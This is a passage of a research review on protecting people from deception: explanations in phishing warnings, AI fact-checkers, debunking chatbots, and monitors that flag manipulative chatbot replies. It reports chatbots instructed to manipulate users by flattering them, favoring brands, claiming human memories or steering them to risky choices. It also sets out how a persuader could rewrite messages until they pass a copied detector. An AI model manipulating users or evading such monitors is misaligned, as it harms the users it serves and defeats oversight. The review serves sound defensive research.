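People who had seen explanations judged an average of 6.44 of the eight pages correctly, compared with 5.16 for those who hadn't. (The page-by-page results imply 5.03 rather than 5.16.) The improvement was statistically significant on phishing pages and narrowly missed significance on genuine ones. The explanations didn't just make people suspicious of everything, as the scam tips in Kenya seemed to do. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from the group averages, was about 1.8 with explanations and 0.7 without. The least knowledgeable participants gained the most.

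The test was favorable to the explanations because the researchers chose new phishing pages with the same kinds of signs that the explanations had just pointed out, and people judged them within the same 25-minute session. If the lesson fades as quickly as other phishing training, much of the gain could disappear within weeks. A browser could repeat the lesson by explaining every phishing warning, but most people rarely see these warnings.

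The experiment also didn't measure whether people leave a flagged page more often when the warning includes an explanation. They might not, since more informative email and certificate warnings did little to change behavior. The main reason to include explanations is that they may protect people on later pages that have no warning.

### AI as a fact-checker

An AI fact-checker can check far more claims than humans can, but its mistakes also affect what people believe. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no fact-checks, fact-checks by humans, fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or a button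 that revealed ChatGPT's answer.

The table shows how each kind of fact-check changed discernment (the share of true headlines accepted minus the share of false ones), in percentage points.

| Fact-checks | Change in discernment, belief | Change in discernment, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +18.1 | +9.0 |
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, shown on request | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Only the human fact-checks made a statistically significant difference, even though ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. Counting "unsure" as wrong, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts ChatGPT's accuracy at about 52%.

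The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points but barely changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT did well on false headlines but badly on true ones, where people had much more to gain from help. This fits the wider finding that people make more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news.

ChatGPT's errors also did direct harm. When it called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share rose by 9.8. Some readers may have taken ChatGPT's "it is possible" as mild support. But ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines, so those increases could reflect something peculiar to those two.

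Newer models can search the web, which should reduce the number of unsure verdicts. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 chatbots that searched either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets. The 705 American participants rated their trust in each of eight headlines before and after questioning a chatbot about it. Trust rose in true headlines and fell in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's. The chatbot's politics mattered only for headlines far from the user's views. When those headlines were true, a chatbot from the other side raised trust less than one from the user's own side.

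Wrong and inconclusive answers still changed people's trust, so better models have made harmful verdicts less common but haven't made people better at resisting them. How common these verdicts are depends on the topic. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented problems with Grok, X's chatbot, which people used to check claims in the first days of the 2025 war. Searching the web can't help much with an event that reliable outlets haven't covered yet.

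Searching also helps only if the model can judge what it finds. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models in 670,000 trials and found that a source's popularity influenced the models more than its reliability did, although both effects were small. Outside evidence helped most when the model already had the right answer. Simple changes to the instructions fixed part of the problem.

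Many people ask for such verdicts anyway. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from the chatbots Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Labels can also reach people who would not ask because they have no doubts about a claim.

### Chatbots that argue people out of false beliefs

A chatbot can go beyond a fact-check's verdict and answer a person's particular reasons for a belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Boissin and colleagues got similar results when the AI was presented as a human expert, which suggests that the arguments matter more than any special trust in machines.

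These conversations protect people by persuading them, and the same method can do harm. In a preliminary 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, AI was as effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at decreasing it. The protection therefore depends on someone instructing the chatbot to argue for the truth.

A warning that makes people resist a chatbot's arguments can also make them resist a correction, as happened in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions. A general notice on every chatbot would presumably make people somewhat more resistant to the helpful ones too.

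### Monitors for conversations with another AI

Two experiments in 2026 tested tools that alert people during a conversation with a manipulative chatbot. Both tools reduced the chatbot's influence, but one had a high false alarm rate and the other relied on information that a monitor wouldn't have in real use.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a monitor, an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks at suspicious replies. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate the user in ten of its 28 replies, by flattering them, favoring a brand, claiming to have human memories, slipping in an unrequested topic or encouraging something harmful. After each of these ten replies, the user could follow or reject the chatbot's suggestion.

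The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Two groups got a briefing on manipulation before the chat, and one of them also wrote a manipulative message as an exercise. Two others got alerts during the chat, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer in writing.

| Protection | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
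| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that users had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alerts made a statistically significant difference, an 18-point reduction. In one case, the chatbot recommended the more expensive and lower-rated of two real hotels. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who got these alerts. But the groups were small, and the results don't establish that these alerts work better than a briefing. Everyone talked to the manipulative chatbot, so we also don't know how much of its influence the alerts removed.

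The alerts changed choices without making people noticeably more aware of manipulation. In the experiment as a whole, 80% of participants never used the button for reporting a manipulative message, and those who got the dismissible alerts didn't report more manipulation afterward than the unprotected group. In the shopping experiment, by contrast, labels raised awareness but had no clear effect on purchases. The difference may be that the dog's alerts came with a question about the specific reply, just before the user made a choice. People may have reconsidered the hotel without concluding that anyone had manipulated them.

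In the group with dismissible alerts, the monitor detected 87% of the manipulative replies (missing an average of 1.3 of ten) and raised false alarms on 23% of the others (an average of 4.1 of 18). A few of these apparent errors occurred because the chatbot didn't always follow its instructions.

About two thirds of the monitor's alerts were correct, but only because more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If one reply in 100 were manipulative, the same monitor would flag about 9 of the 10 manipulative replies in every 1,000, along with 224 harmless ones. Fewer than 4% of its alerts would be correct, and users would soon have good reason to ignore them.

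Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering people toward risky decisions when they asked about managing money. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked its manipulative replies, and users could click to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve.

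With the alerts, people moved 3.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points without them, a reduction of 78%. The estimated difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). The 78% figure may be too low, because people discussed statements they had initially rated low, and some of those ratings would probably have risen anyway.

The reduction is larger than the one from intent warnings in politics, possibly because these alerts told people about a harmful aim and pointed to it in the text. But people don't always do what they plan to do, and the alerts lowered their plans to act on the advice by less than they lowered their opinion of the chatbot's ethics.

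The main weakness is that the alerts came from the tactic the chatbot had to choose before writing each reply, so the monitor didn't detect anything. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was barely above chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. The experiment therefore shows what accurate alerts could do, but not whether anyone can produce them.

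Human coders agreed much better about the manipulation in the AI Watchdog experiment, at 0.78. The chatbot in that experiment used five fairly blatant kinds of manipulation, while the DISARM chatbot could choose among 17 tactics and was instructed to be subtle. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that detection works best on the manipulation people can most easily spot themselves.

Even among people who saw accurate alerts, about 40% of messages showed no resistance to the chatbot, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. Everyone had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether alerts lead people to end the conversation. Ending it is usually better than arguing well with a chatbot that works against the user's interests. Smith and colleagues worry that a monitor could make a harmful conversation feel safe to continue.

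### Can a capable persuader beat these defenses?

Pessimists argue that all such defenses will eventually fail. A capable persuader can stick to true statements, so fact-checking won't catch it. It can also test its messages against a detector and rewrite any that the detector flags. Its targets will tire of alerts, and will heed only those from a source they trust.

Fact-checking can't catch a chatbot that misleads with true statements, but a monitor can look for other signs. In the AI Watchdog experiment, the chatbot had instructions to promote the worse hotel by describing it warmly in two or three sentences and its rival in one plain sentence, which it could do without saying anything false. Yet in a sample of 13 replies that favored one brand in this way, one coder identified 11 and the other 12. A defender could also have a second AI supply the facts that the first left out, without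 judging intent. That would take the user time, but it would also help against a chatbot that is one-sided by accident. The failure of the DISARM classifier is evidence that monitors may not catch subtler tactics.

Attackers are already using AI to write phishing messages with fewer obvious spelling and grammar mistakes, which makes them harder to tell from routine email, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of the research. Advice to look for bad spelling is therefore becoming less useful, as are warnings whose explanations repeat that advice. One study cited in *SoK* found that AI could produce personalized phishing 96% faster than people could, with more than twice the engagement.

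Adapting helps a persuader more if it can test its messages against the detector in advance. If a monitor catches 87% of manipulative messages, a persuader with its own copy needs about eight drafts, on average, to find one that passes. The AI Watchdog team chose a model that anyone can download so that a future version could run privately on the user's device, but this also makes it easy for a persuader to get a copy. A persuader that couldn't test would have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting ten manipulative messages in a row past the monitor, if each message's chance of passing were independent. But a single flag would mean little because of false alarms. An honest conversation of 28 replies would set off about six alerts, compared with about 13 in a manipulative one, so a monitor that judged whole conversations should do better than one that judged each reply separately.

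Defenders benefit from better AI as well. On the AI Watchdog team's test, the accuracy of nine candidate models ranged from 40% to 92%, so a defender can gain a great deal by switching models. The largest model is not always necessary. In Saha Roy and colleagues' tests, the small model they chose scored 9.1 out of 10 for reliability, while one more than 20 times its size scored 9.4 and took almost a minute per warning. However, that task was narrow and came with a list of signs to look for. Nobody has an equally good list for open-ended persuasion, where progress in AI may help the persuader more than the defender.

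Evasion can also reduce the persuader's influence, as it did for the shopping chatbot that hid its intent. And some defenses depend on facts that a scammer can't change by rewording the scam. In 2026 Google announced a feature that uses a bank's app to check whether a call that appears to come from the bank is real (*What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*). If it isn't, the phone ends the call before the user hears the scammer. The feature covers only participating banks whose app the user has installed, and a scammer can still call from another number and pose as the police.

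Blocking is also the best way to avoid alert fatigue, because it gives users no warnings to tire of. Android now prevents people from switching off its malware scanner or changing certain other sensitive settings during a call with an unknown contact. Sharma reports that on the newest Pixel phones in the United States, an AI can answer unknown callers and ask follow-up questions if they are vague. The user reads a live transcript and decides whether to pick up. With these measures, a false alarm can block something legitimate instead of wasting the user's attention. A person may miss a genuine call from a hospital or be unable to get help with a setting, and Google's announcements don't include figures on how often that happens.

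Alerts can remain useful if they are rare, as Chrome's warnings about unencrypted sites are. But both monitoring experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people would still respond after a month. The app-store experiment suggests that people would respond less over time even if every alert were correct.

People can trust a bad defender as easily as a good one. Mr W trusted a caller who claimed to be protecting his account, and the trust that lets an AI fact-checker's correct answers help people also lets its errors mislead them. An AI that acts for its user can also fail to follow its own credibility ratings. In tests reported in *Beyond Belief* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every fake request for a password or payment but acted on 48% of false notices about matters such as schedules and locations, although it had rated those notices as not credible.

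But a defense doesn't need everyone's trust to work. Fact-check labels affected people who distrusted fact-checkers, and people updated their views after talking to a chatbot from the other political side. It also helps if the monitor and the chatbot belong to different companies, since a company that profits from a chatbot's recommendations has little reason to flag them. Outsiders can test an independent monitor on conversations where they already know what it should flag, and publish its error rates.

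When a tool blocks a scam, the user doesn't have to trust a warning at the moment of danger. But blocking gives whoever runs the tool more power, which users have to accept beforehand. They can accept it more easily for fraud than for politics, because a bank can confirm that it isn't calling and almost nobody wants to hear from an impostor. No comparable authority can confirm that a political argument is unfair, and many people would object to software that kept them from hearing it.
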